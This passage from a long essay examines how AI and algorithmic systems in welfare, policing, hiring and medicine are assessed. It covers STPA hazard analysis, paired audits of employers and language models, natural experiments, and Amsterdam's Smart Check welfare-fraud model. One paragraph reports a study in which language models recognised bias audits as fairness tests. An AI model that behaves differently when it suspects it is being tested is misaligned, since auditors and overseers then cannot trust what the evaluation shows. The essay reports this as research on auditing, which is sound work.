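| Dutch intelligence officers select and replace predictions | Adds a controller that was missing from the control structure | The force must record who changed a prediction and why |
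| Nurses turn the sepsis score into a telephone call | Adds another missing controller, with its own limits on time and authority | The hospital must keep enough trained nurses on the display |
| Police stops raise the score that leads to more stops | Corrects a false assumption that new data are independent feedback | A stop that uncovers no crime must not add points |
| A tired social worker accepts an invented sentence | Replaces "user error" with a realistic loss scenario | Staff must have time to check a summary, and the client must be able to correct it |

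An analyst working from manuals could have found the third of these, because the points system was written down. The other three depended on what people did with the software.

One official safety analysis has already included such findings. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan, a sociologist, describes how the Columbia board called her to testify, then took her on as a researcher and published a chapter she wrote. NASA, which had ignored her book, later asked for her advice on the changes the board recommended.

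### Whether one site can stand for others

The usual objection to studying one police force or hospital is that the findings describe only that place. This is true of how common a practice is. Brayne's work can't show how many police departments score people for being stopped, and the Duke study can't show how often nurses have to make a sepsis tool work.

A study of one site can still disprove a general claim, such as that a prediction reaches managers unchanged. It can also reveal a process that researchers then look for in a very different place. Brayne and Angèle Christin compared fieldwork in a police department with fieldwork in a criminal court, and found that staff in both resisted predictive software by ignoring it or by obscuring the data it relied on. Vaughan defends case studies on similar grounds, and points out that she predicted another shuttle accident in her 1996 book. That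 prediction gives her argument limited support, because she gave no date and the shuttle was already known to be dangerous.

The objection hardly matters to an assessor examining a single agency, because the assessment is only about that agency. It does matter to a supplier that sells the same product to forty councils. The supplier could pay for fieldwork in two or three councils that differ in size and workload, then use the findings to decide what to measure in all forty. For example, if the fieldworkers see social workers accepting summaries without reading them, the supplier can use the software's logs to count the councils where staff typically approve a long summary within ten seconds.

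## Measuring effects on the public: audits, natural experiments and interviews

A supplier's logs can show that social workers approve summaries too quickly, but not whether any client lost help because of it. To find that out, someone has to study the people on the receiving end. Social scientists have three main ways of doing so:

| Method | Question it answers | Where a safety assessment needs it |
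|---|---|---|
| **Paired audit** | Does the system treat two people differently because of one trait? | Testing a safety constraint before launch and after each update |
| **Natural experiment** | What changed because the system arrived? | Checking during use whether safeguards work and benefits appear |
| **Interviews, surveys and baseline studies** | What has happened to people that nobody thought to record? | Listing losses at the start, and adding missing ones later |

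### Paired audits of employers

In a paired audit, researchers submit two applications that match in every relevant way except one trait, such as race, and compare the responses. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s to study housing discrimination.

In *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, the sociologist Pager (2003) sent a pair of young white men and a pair of young Black men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The men in each pair applied to the same employers with similar qualifications, but one reported a drug conviction and 18 months in prison. They swapped roles every week so that differences in looks or charm would cancel out. Across 350 employers, the callback rate was 34% for white applicants without a record, 17% for white applicants with one, and 14% for Black applicants without one, which was nearly three times the rate for Black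 applicants with one.

Earlier researchers had used surveys to compare former prisoners with other men, but they could not rule out that something else, such as addiction, had led to both prison and unemployment. Pager avoided this problem by inventing the conviction and assigning it at random. The comparison between races is slightly weaker because the white and Black pairs visited different employers, and one pair may have made a better impression.

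Human testers also know what the study is about, which may affect how they behave. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this by sending paper résumés. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a typically white or typically Black name. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. A better résumé raised callbacks by 27% for white names but only 8% for Black names.

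The study measured callbacks, so it can't show who would have got the job or at what salary. It also covered only distinctive names and jobs advertised in newspapers.

### How large an audit needs to be

Chance alone would produce some difference between two groups of résumés. The table works through the calculation for this study, assuming 2,500 résumés in each group:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
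|---|---|---|
| Difference | 9.65% − 6.45% | 3.2 percentage points |
| Standard error | √[(0.0965 × 0.9035 + 0.0645 × 0.9355) ÷ 2,500] | 0.77 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.2 ± 1.96 × 0.77 | 1.7 to 4.7 points |
| Résumés needed per group | (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0965 × 0.9035 + 0.0645 × 0.9355) ÷ 0.032² | about 1,130 |

The standard error is the typical amount by which the difference would vary if the researchers repeated the study. The confidence interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, which also fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

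The last row gives the number of résumés needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Smaller gaps take more résumés to detect. If the callback rates were 9.65% and 8.05%, half the original gap, an auditor would need about 4,900 résumés in each group. The calculation treats every résumé as independent, although most employers received four. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their result holds when they account for this.

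### Paired audits of language models

Sending thousands of applications to a language model is much easier than sending them to employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one typically white and the other typically Black, and the task was to decide whether to invite each one to a phone interview.

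OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, treated both applicants the same in about 94% of pairs. In the others, it favoured the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. That difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points (confidence interval 1.8 to 2.4). Pairing makes the estimate more precise because everything the two applicants share drops out of the comparison.

None of the 13 models released since then significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but the older generation consists of one model. That model also invited 91% of applicants, far more than employers do, so its gap is hard to compare with the gaps in field experiments.

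The result can also depend on which decision the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 résumés into twelve versions each, with the same work history but different signs of gender and race. They asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male version, whether the model was playing an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. The suggested jobs differed much less.

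Both audits tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It invited women to interview slightly more often than men in the first, and estimated higher salaries for men in the second. An employer who had seen only one of these results would misjudge the model. The audits also used different cues. Keita and colleagues described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic", and this wording accounted for a good part of the salary gap.

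An audit's result can depend on which cue signals a user's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit statements of race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on identical questions, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

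Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked all four equally, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups after correction for multiple testing, without which about two would appear significant by chance.

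Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that their method could find them. The method reliably found disparities of a quarter of a place or more, but not the much smaller ones that earlier research had reported. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more. An employer could remove that advantage by shuffling the list.

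The noise floor, or how often a model changes its answer to an unchanged question, also complicates audits. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing the name altered its answer in 9% of cases, that would be almost no evidence of bias. An auditor has to check whether the changes favour one group, as they did in the split of 953 pairs to 443.

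Young and Matthews tested 17 models on medical cases involving pain. Where names signalled a patient's group, they used two names per group so that one unusual name could not decide the result. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models' ratings of patients' pain differed between groups by no more than one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids is less reassuring because their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, and failing to detect a difference that large does not show that a system is safe. The choice of model and settings affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on that choice, the same reference patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

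A paired audit would have missed the fault in the hospital algorithm that predicted spending, because matching removes the differences in spending that made the algorithm unfair. An auditor can use matched pairs to test a constraint such as "a change of name must not change the decision", but needs data on real people to find out who is subject to the system's decisions and how badly an error hurts them.

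### Natural experiments with administrative records

In a natural experiment, a tool reaches some places or people but not others, for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared. Researchers use existing records, such as court files or hospital admissions, to compare the two groups.

Suppose one county starts using a risk score to investigate benefit claims and its neighbour does not. Over the next year, the share of claimants behind on their rent rises from 10% to 15% in the first county and from 9% to 12% in the second. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the score would appear to have caused a rise of five percentage points. The neighbour's rise suggests that three of those points would have happened anyway, perhaps because rents went up, which leaves two to attribute to the score. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

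The method assumes that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the score. Researchers can check whether the counties changed by the same amount in earlier years, but can't prove that this would have continued. If the first county also closed its advice centre that year, the estimate would be wrong.

Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a cut-off score, who should be nearly alike. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and staff don't move people across it. The result applies only to people near the cut-off.

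*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk, so a test of the tool's accuracy would have given the same result before and after. Yet after the recommendation was introduced, lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50% relative to the change in high-risk cases.

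The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions. Albright estimated that they had already done so in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. Even after that adjustment, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Albright suggests that this was because judges could share the blame for mistakes with whoever designed the tool. In an STPA, the label on a score would therefore count as a control action.

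Even when a tool changes what judges order, it may have little effect on the outcome a government wants. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that tools in Kentucky and Virginia recommended less incarceration but had little effect on it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that risk scores influenced judges' sentencing, but that incarceration did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve. A 2019 version of the paper attributes this partly to leniency towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as likely to reoffend. Judges may have had good reason to be lenient, since many people regard youth as grounds for a lighter sentence.

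Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it in bail cases.

Child protection workers seem to have used their discretion much better. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in which an American agency let teams of social workers see a risk score for a random selection of reported families. Because the selection was random, the trial was a true experiment and did not need the assumptions of a natural one. The score predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Children whose scores were shown to the teams later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose scores were not shown.

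The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated no more families overall, and no more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through family history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Workers with the tool also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm, but this finding is much less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample. An accuracy test could have shown that the score predicts foster care, but it would not have measured these effects.

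Administrative records limit what such studies can find. Hospital data omit abuse that never leads to an admission, and court data can't show whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### People who disappear from the records

A family wrongly accused of benefit fraud may never claim again. The agency's records would then show one fewer claimant, and its count of wrongly stopped benefits might even fall. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), Sarah Brayne found evidence of such avoidance in two large American surveys. People who had been stopped, arrested or jailed were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups, which makes general withdrawal from society a less likely explanation. The study concerned contact with the police, so whether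 AI systems have the same effect remains to be tested.

A researcher can find people who have given up on benefits through food banks, tenants' groups and clinics, but not by starting from the agency's list of claimants. The researcher deliberately interviews people in different situations, such as someone who speaks little English and someone without a phone, and stops when new interviews reveal no new kinds of problem. These interviews can identify problems but can't measure how common they are.

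A survey of randomly chosen addresses can estimate how many people have stopped claiming benefits. If 10% of 400 respondents say they have stopped, the margin of error is about three percentage points. That margin does not account for people who refuse to answer, and people who avoid officials may well avoid surveys too.

Researchers turn interviews into evidence by coding them, which means labelling each passage by what it describes. Two people should do this separately, using written definitions. Suppose each labels 10 out of 100 passages "stopped seeking help", but only five are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 passages, which sounds good, but two people labelling 10% at random would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

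**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers would need to make the definition more precise before counting anything.

Interviews and surveys are a poor way to detect discrimination. A rejected applicant never sees how the employer treated other applicants, and employers don't describe their own behaviour accurately. Pager compared the Milwaukee audit with a survey of employers and found that the employers' answers "vastly understate[d] the barriers" that Black applicants and former prisoners faced.

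People affected by a system can also do some of the research themselves. Oduro and Kneese's *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* describes researchers at the University of Washington who recorded their own use of generative AI over several months to find out how accessible it was. They noticed subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of its output. Kathryn, the Michigan patient, did much the same when she looked into her opioid score.

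A baseline community study records conditions in a place before the system is introduced, such as how many eligible households claim benefits, whom they ask for help, and how many are behind on the rent. Researchers repeat the study later and measure what changed, ideally comparing the changes with those in a similar town without the system, as in a natural experiment. This comes close to the comparison a social impact assessment requires. The agency has to pay for the first round before launch, because researchers can't measure those earlier conditions once the system is running.

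### Law and McCall's agenda

Sociologists have mostly studied AI's effects on society or used AI as a research tool. Law and McCall (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Policymaking*, call for a third kind of research, on how the public can govern AI in ways that reduce inequality. They contrast two American approaches. The safety-based approach, set out in a 2023 framework from the government's standards institute, manages risks to life, health, property and the environment. The equity-based approach, set out in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, starts from civil rights and fair treatment. Law and McCall consider the safety-based approach dominant but inadequate, because it neglects inequality and leaves too much to technology companies.

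Their agenda has two steps, according to a summary by the Stone Center (2024), the research centre where McCall is associate director. Sociologists should first study how companies influence debates on AI policy. They should then organise research around four questions:

- how AI interacts with social structure
- how different groups define equity and inclusion in AI, and campaign for them
- how public information differs from companies' proprietary data
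- how the governance of AI can strengthen democratic participation

Audits and natural experiments mainly help with the first question, and interviews with the second. The third partly determines whether anyone can do the research, since natural experiments require records. The agenda is less useful for assessing a particular system, because it names subjects to study but does not specify a study design or what result should lead to a change.

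It also depends on a government that wants such research. Law and McCall listed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a development under both approaches, but his successor revoked it in January 2025. The contrast between safety and equity describes two sets of policy documents and does not show that safety methods must ignore inequality. Jatho and colleagues included inequality among the losses they listed for the opioid score.

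### Slow studies and fast-changing models

Albright's findings about a 2011 policy change appeared in 2025. Few public bodies will wait that long, and a supplier may replace its model several times in the meantime. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026, so an assessor who relied on the 2023 result would now be wrong.

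The objection has little force against paired audits, which can be published soon after a model's release. Gao and colleagues published theirs in June 2026, and the newest model they tested had come out in April. The objection is also weaker against slow studies of people and rules, which often change more slowly than software. If judges follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, they may do so regardless of which system produced it.

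For effects on the public, the usual reply is that agencies can release a system in stages and monitor it continuously. An agency with forty offices could draw lots to decide which ones get the model first, and use the others for comparison. How well this works depends on the harm. The formula for the résumés gives these numbers for detecting a doubling:

| Harm | Without the model | With the model | Households needed in each group |
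|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped payment | 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| Eviction | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A large agency could detect the first within weeks if someone promptly checks which payments were wrongly stopped. Detecting the second takes twenty times as many households, and evictions may come months after the payment stops. Both would actually require even more households, because those served by the same office tend to have similar experiences.

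The supplier might also update the model during the study. The agency could use a contractual right to postpone updates, which keeps the comparison to one version but may leave known faults in place. Or it could accept the updates and measure the effect of using this supplier's product as it changes. The agency often needs to know that overall effect, but measuring it would not show which version caused any harm.

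Continuous monitoring raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agency tests every month for a difference between groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real harm.

Staged release and monitoring therefore answer the objection for harms that are common, quick and already recorded. They reveal little about people who have stopped seeking help, although the agency could pay for a few dozen interviews at each stage before extending the system to more offices. If a chatbot reaches the whole public at once, there is no comparison group. The company could create one by first giving the new version to a random share of users, but outside researchers would learn the result only if the company published it.

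## Who decides what counts as a harm

An agency's monitoring can detect a rise in evictions only if somebody has decided to count them. A hazard analysis likewise begins with a list of losses that somebody has chosen, and it produces no requirements for losses left off that list.

Benefit claimants might list different harms from the managers of a benefits agency. In December 2021 a committee of Rotterdam's city council discussed a "Black Book of Welfare Abuses", a collection of recipients' bad experiences with the welfare system (Kersing, 2026). Earlier that year the Dutch trade union FNV (2021) had argued in a letter that prejudiced treatment by an algorithm is unacceptable even if nobody's benefit is wrongly stopped. An assessor who listed only wrongly stopped payments as harms could have approved a system that the union considered harmful.

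### Harms and impacts

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues distinguish harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which are measures that institutions use in place of harms to hold somebody to account. For example, an environmental assessment compares the pollution expected in a river if a factory is built with the level expected if it isn't. It does not measure the illnesses that follow or how many families stop swimming there.

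On this view, regulators, companies, experts and affected people decide what to measure at the same time as they decide who must answer to whom, so assessors do not simply find impacts. The paper calls this process "co-construction". The harm from the factory's pollution is still real, but it took a negotiation to make the owner answerable for pollutants and not for lost swimming.

The harm an agency records can be much smaller than the harm it causes. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops 200 payments but counts a stop as wrong only when the claimant wins an appeal. If 40 claimants appeal and win, the agency records 40 wrongful stops. It could lower that figure by making appeals harder, which would leave more people without money.

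Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment holds nobody to account unless it goes to a forum, a body that can question it and demand changes. In many human rights assessments, the company is its own forum. Their main example is a 2018 assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which a consultancy carried out while working with the company. Under the right to security, the consultancy recorded that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military, but no outside body could require it to do more.

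Measures that stay close to the harm itself are hard to compare across cases. An eviction means something different to a family with relatives nearby than to one without, and a regulator comparing forty agencies needs a figure that means the same thing in each. Metcalf and colleagues accept that some proxy is necessary, but they want affected communities and several kinds of expert to keep checking whether it still matches the harm. By their own argument, this is likely to be difficult, because the people who suffer most usually have the least influence over the assessment.

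People with no formal role can sometimes add an impact to the list. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, showed that commercial face-analysis software was least accurate for darker-skinned women. A follow-up study a year later found significantly less bias in the products the project had tested than in similar products it had not. The companies whose products were tested could have ignored the findings, though, because no forum required them to respond.

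### Mapping a Dutch benefits tool

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried opening an STPA to outsiders. One of them, Roel Dobbe, had co-written the 2024 guidelines for using the method on AI. They studied a Dutch city, which they do not name, and a tool called Avola that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola doesn't learn from data. It applies rules that a contractor has translated from the written law, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

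The city describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. The entry covers the data, the legal basis, the caseworker's role and how to complain. It also records that the city has assessed the tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

Eight people took part: four city employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff, and two people from the civil society organisations European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Open State Foundation. The researchers interviewed the city employees, drew a first map of the system, and held a workshop where the four outsiders discussed the register. Two of the employees and all four outsiders then joined mapping workshops, with a separate workshop for each group. Each three-hour workshop began with an example of an STPA on a different welfare system. Participants spent 40 minutes working alone with a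 large printed map and 11 questions, adding whatever they thought was missing, and another 40 minutes comparing notes.

The researchers combined the six maps into one, with colours to show who had added what. City employees added the chain of political control, from the aldermen who commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. The civil society participants added routes for complaints, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments, when, and for which version of the software.

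With this map, the researchers did the STPA themselves. The part they published has three losses: a person is denied benefits, the system's performance deteriorates, and a person cannot contest a decision. Four scenarios show how these could come about. They follow one wrong decision as it moves further from the caseworker's desk, and they draw on different sources:

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What the register entry did not show |
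|---|---|---|
| **A. The caseworker** | Avola uses out-of-date personal data, and the caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law" | An ombudsman employee raised the out-of-date data. A civil society participant pointed out that caseworkers may lack time to disagree, or have to justify doing so |
| **B. The complaint** | Staff settle each complaint separately, so nobody notices a pattern or asks the contractor for a correction | An interview revealed that complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. The internal rights assessment showed that the city did not track error rates |
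| **C. The ombudsman** | The ombudsman can't find out how the contractor turned the law into rules, and so can't answer the claimant | The internal assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them |
| **D. The court** | Campaigners or the ombudsman want to sue but have no evidence of error | Asked about errors, the internal assessment calls them "so marginal that no number can be attached" |

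de Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards behind any of the three losses. That is right about the detailed routes to each loss. Anyone could guess from the register that a benefits tool might wrongly refuse someone, but not that the complaint might return to the same caseworker without anyone counting it. The participants can't take all the credit, however, since much of scenarios B to D depends on an internal document that the city let the researchers read. All four scenarios are also hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

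The ombudsman's staff added least to the map, and they objected to the method. One said their work was "more about the human interest" and that the map represented "a completely different way of thinking". The other noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. They wanted to know how a decision affected a person, which a diagram of commands and feedback does not show. The loss would be recorded as "denial of benefits eligibility" both for someone who borrowed from a sister for a week and for someone who stopped buying medicine.

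No benefit claimants took part. The researchers chose intermediaries because, they reasoned, people can tell when a system has harmed them but often need experts to prove it and obtain redress. Consulting intermediaries is a sensible way to find gaps in a complaints procedure, but a weaker way to find out what claimants regard as a loss. The researchers also drew up the list of losses themselves. Because STPA is complex, they had participants work only on the map and completed the other steps on their own.

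### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam had already asked benefit recipients about a more contentious system. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and published the story as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

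The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But after two more meetings its members still opposed the project. They stopped taking part after writing in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

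The city continued, and in May 2022 it tested the model for bias. Lighthouse Reports explains the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The same model could look unfair to either group, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
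| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who should not be | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

City officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. About 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were labelled in the data as worth investigating (calculated from the table). When those rates differ, a model that makes errors can't be equal on every measure, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most. The rates are also open to question because they rest on staff judgements that the city admitted were subjective.

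The officials also tested their own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight it gave to past cases of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. This removed most of the gap by nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

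In a 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with them is less certain than the finding that the model failed to reduce investigations.

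Project staff wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The elected city council agreed with the decision the following April, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

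### Adjusting a system and refusing it

The Participation Council objected to profiling welfare applicants at all, but the city responded by improving the model rather than abandoning it. The reason Groot Wassink eventually gave for ending the project was that the model had failed its tests. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check without anyone having to decide whether the council was right about fundamental rights. The council's opposition may have made the alderman more cautious, since he said that some parties would have "rightly criticized" him, but the published record doesn't show how much it affected his decision.

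The elected city council had more authority but heard about the project too late. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" and had not been asked to approve the project.

How a city words its questions can also make refusal less likely. Amersfoort asked its digital ethics panel three questions about an AI assistant that writes up social workers' conversations: how to give residents enough trust to consent, what unwanted effects the panel foresaw, and what later evaluations should study (Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek, *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort*, 2025). The second question leaves room for serious objections, but none of the three is about whether to use the assistant, an omission Steven Lukes would recognise as power over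 the agenda.

Refusing a system also has consequences. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the council had always said the old process was discriminatory too. She wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied for them.

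Their replies suggest that people need to see the proposed model, the existing procedure and at least one other use of the money side by side. If a city asks only about the model, someone who rejects it may seem to be defending the existing procedure.

### Objections to participation

Critics of participation can point out that 15 people cannot speak for Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Those who volunteer are likely to have more time, more confidence and stronger opinions than the rest. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said there was "too much emotion in that group" for the whole council ever to support Smart Check.

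How well participants represent claimants matters less for listing losses than for choosing between them. De Troya's analysis included the problem of out-of-date data because one ombudsman employee raised it, and the point would be no better if a thousand people had. An agency can therefore let anyone propose a loss and require the analyst to give a written reason for leaving one out. To learn which losses matter most to claimants, it needs a random sample of them, with interviews to reach those who ignore surveys. It should also recruit panel members from groups that its tests might overlook, since a parent on the panel might have asked how Smart Check treated parents.

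Amsterdam tried to address some of this when it replaced its council. It abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after stopping the pilot, because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), does not mention Smart Check. The rules for the successor, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), limit members to two three-year terms, call for a mix of backgrounds and districts, and require the new council to consult clients who are not members. An amendment that October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), reserved at least six seats, on a council of up to twelve, for clients or representatives of their organisations.

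The 2025 rules bar former members of either council so that others get a turn, but this also excludes everyone who had learned how to question Smart Check. An agency could keep some of that experience by staggering members' terms and paying former members to train new ones.

Participation is also work, and it is often unpaid. City employees are normally paid to attend meetings, while a benefit claimant may have to arrange childcare and pay bus fare. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* acknowledges that a citizen panel takes a substantial amount of members' time. Amsterdam's new council members receive a capped expense allowance.

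An agency can pay panel members, but those who depend on it for income may hesitate to oppose it. The agency can reduce this risk by fixing the rate before the project starts, paying the same whatever the panel concludes, and making sure the money doesn't reduce anyone's benefits. Members may also depend on the agency for help with the work. In Amsterdam, officials must write up the new council's advice as the council wishes, which saves members time but leaves the drafting to the body they are advising. A panel with its own small budget could hire someone else to do the drafting.

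A more serious worry is that an agency will use consultation to deflect criticism of a system, even when the people consulted opposed it. Amsterdam's guidelines credit the Participation Council with "valuable input on the design and use" of Smart Check but don't mention that the council asked the city to stop. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use but still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that it was fairer and more accurate than staff. A reader of both would think that the model had succeeded and that claimants had helped design it.

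Affected people could respond by refusing to take part, as the Participation Council eventually did. Refusing denies the agency their approval, but they also lose influence. The council left before the bias tests, so its members had no part in deciding how to correct the model, and the correction made things worse for parents.

If participation is to affect decisions rather than just justify them, the agency has to give up some control. It could ask for views before anyone builds a model, with "don't build it" among the options, and publish objections in the participants' own words beside its summary. Amsterdam's rules already require the city executive to weigh the new council's advice if it arrives on time, usually within six weeks. A stronger rule would send any project that the panel rejects to the elected council for a vote before a pilot could begin. The panel's dozen appointed members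 would not have a veto over public policy, but elected representatives would have to answer their objection. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, go further, arguing that the public needs standing in court and a way to contest both an agency's documents and the forum's judgments.

Finally, affected people disagree with one another. Van der Vliet recalled that "everyone was against" Smart Check, but a panel might easily have split over how to correct it, because the change that helped non-Dutch applicants hurt parents. Some claimants may also welcome stricter checks because fraud by others makes officials suspicious of them too.

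STPA can accommodate much of this disagreement because its list of losses can be any length. An analyst can include a loss that only two panel members care about, note who proposed it, and keep it separate when merging the list. The colours on de Troya's combined map served a similar purpose for the system's parts. The conflict returns when a requirement that protects one group harms another. The panel should then say who would be harmed under each option, and an elected official should choose in public and give reasons.

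## Do assessments change what is built and deployed?

An official who must decide in public and give reasons may still choose what the agency had already planned. Three outcomes are easy to confuse: someone did an assessment, the assessment found a problem, and the decision changed because of that finding. An agency can show that an assessment was done by producing the document, but to show that it changed the decision, the agency needs some idea of what it would have done otherwise.

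Amsterdam tested Smart Check, found that the model failed, and dropped it. These steps don't always occur together. An agency may find a serious harm and continue with the project anyway, and a company may drop a tool just to avoid assessing it.

### Five instruments

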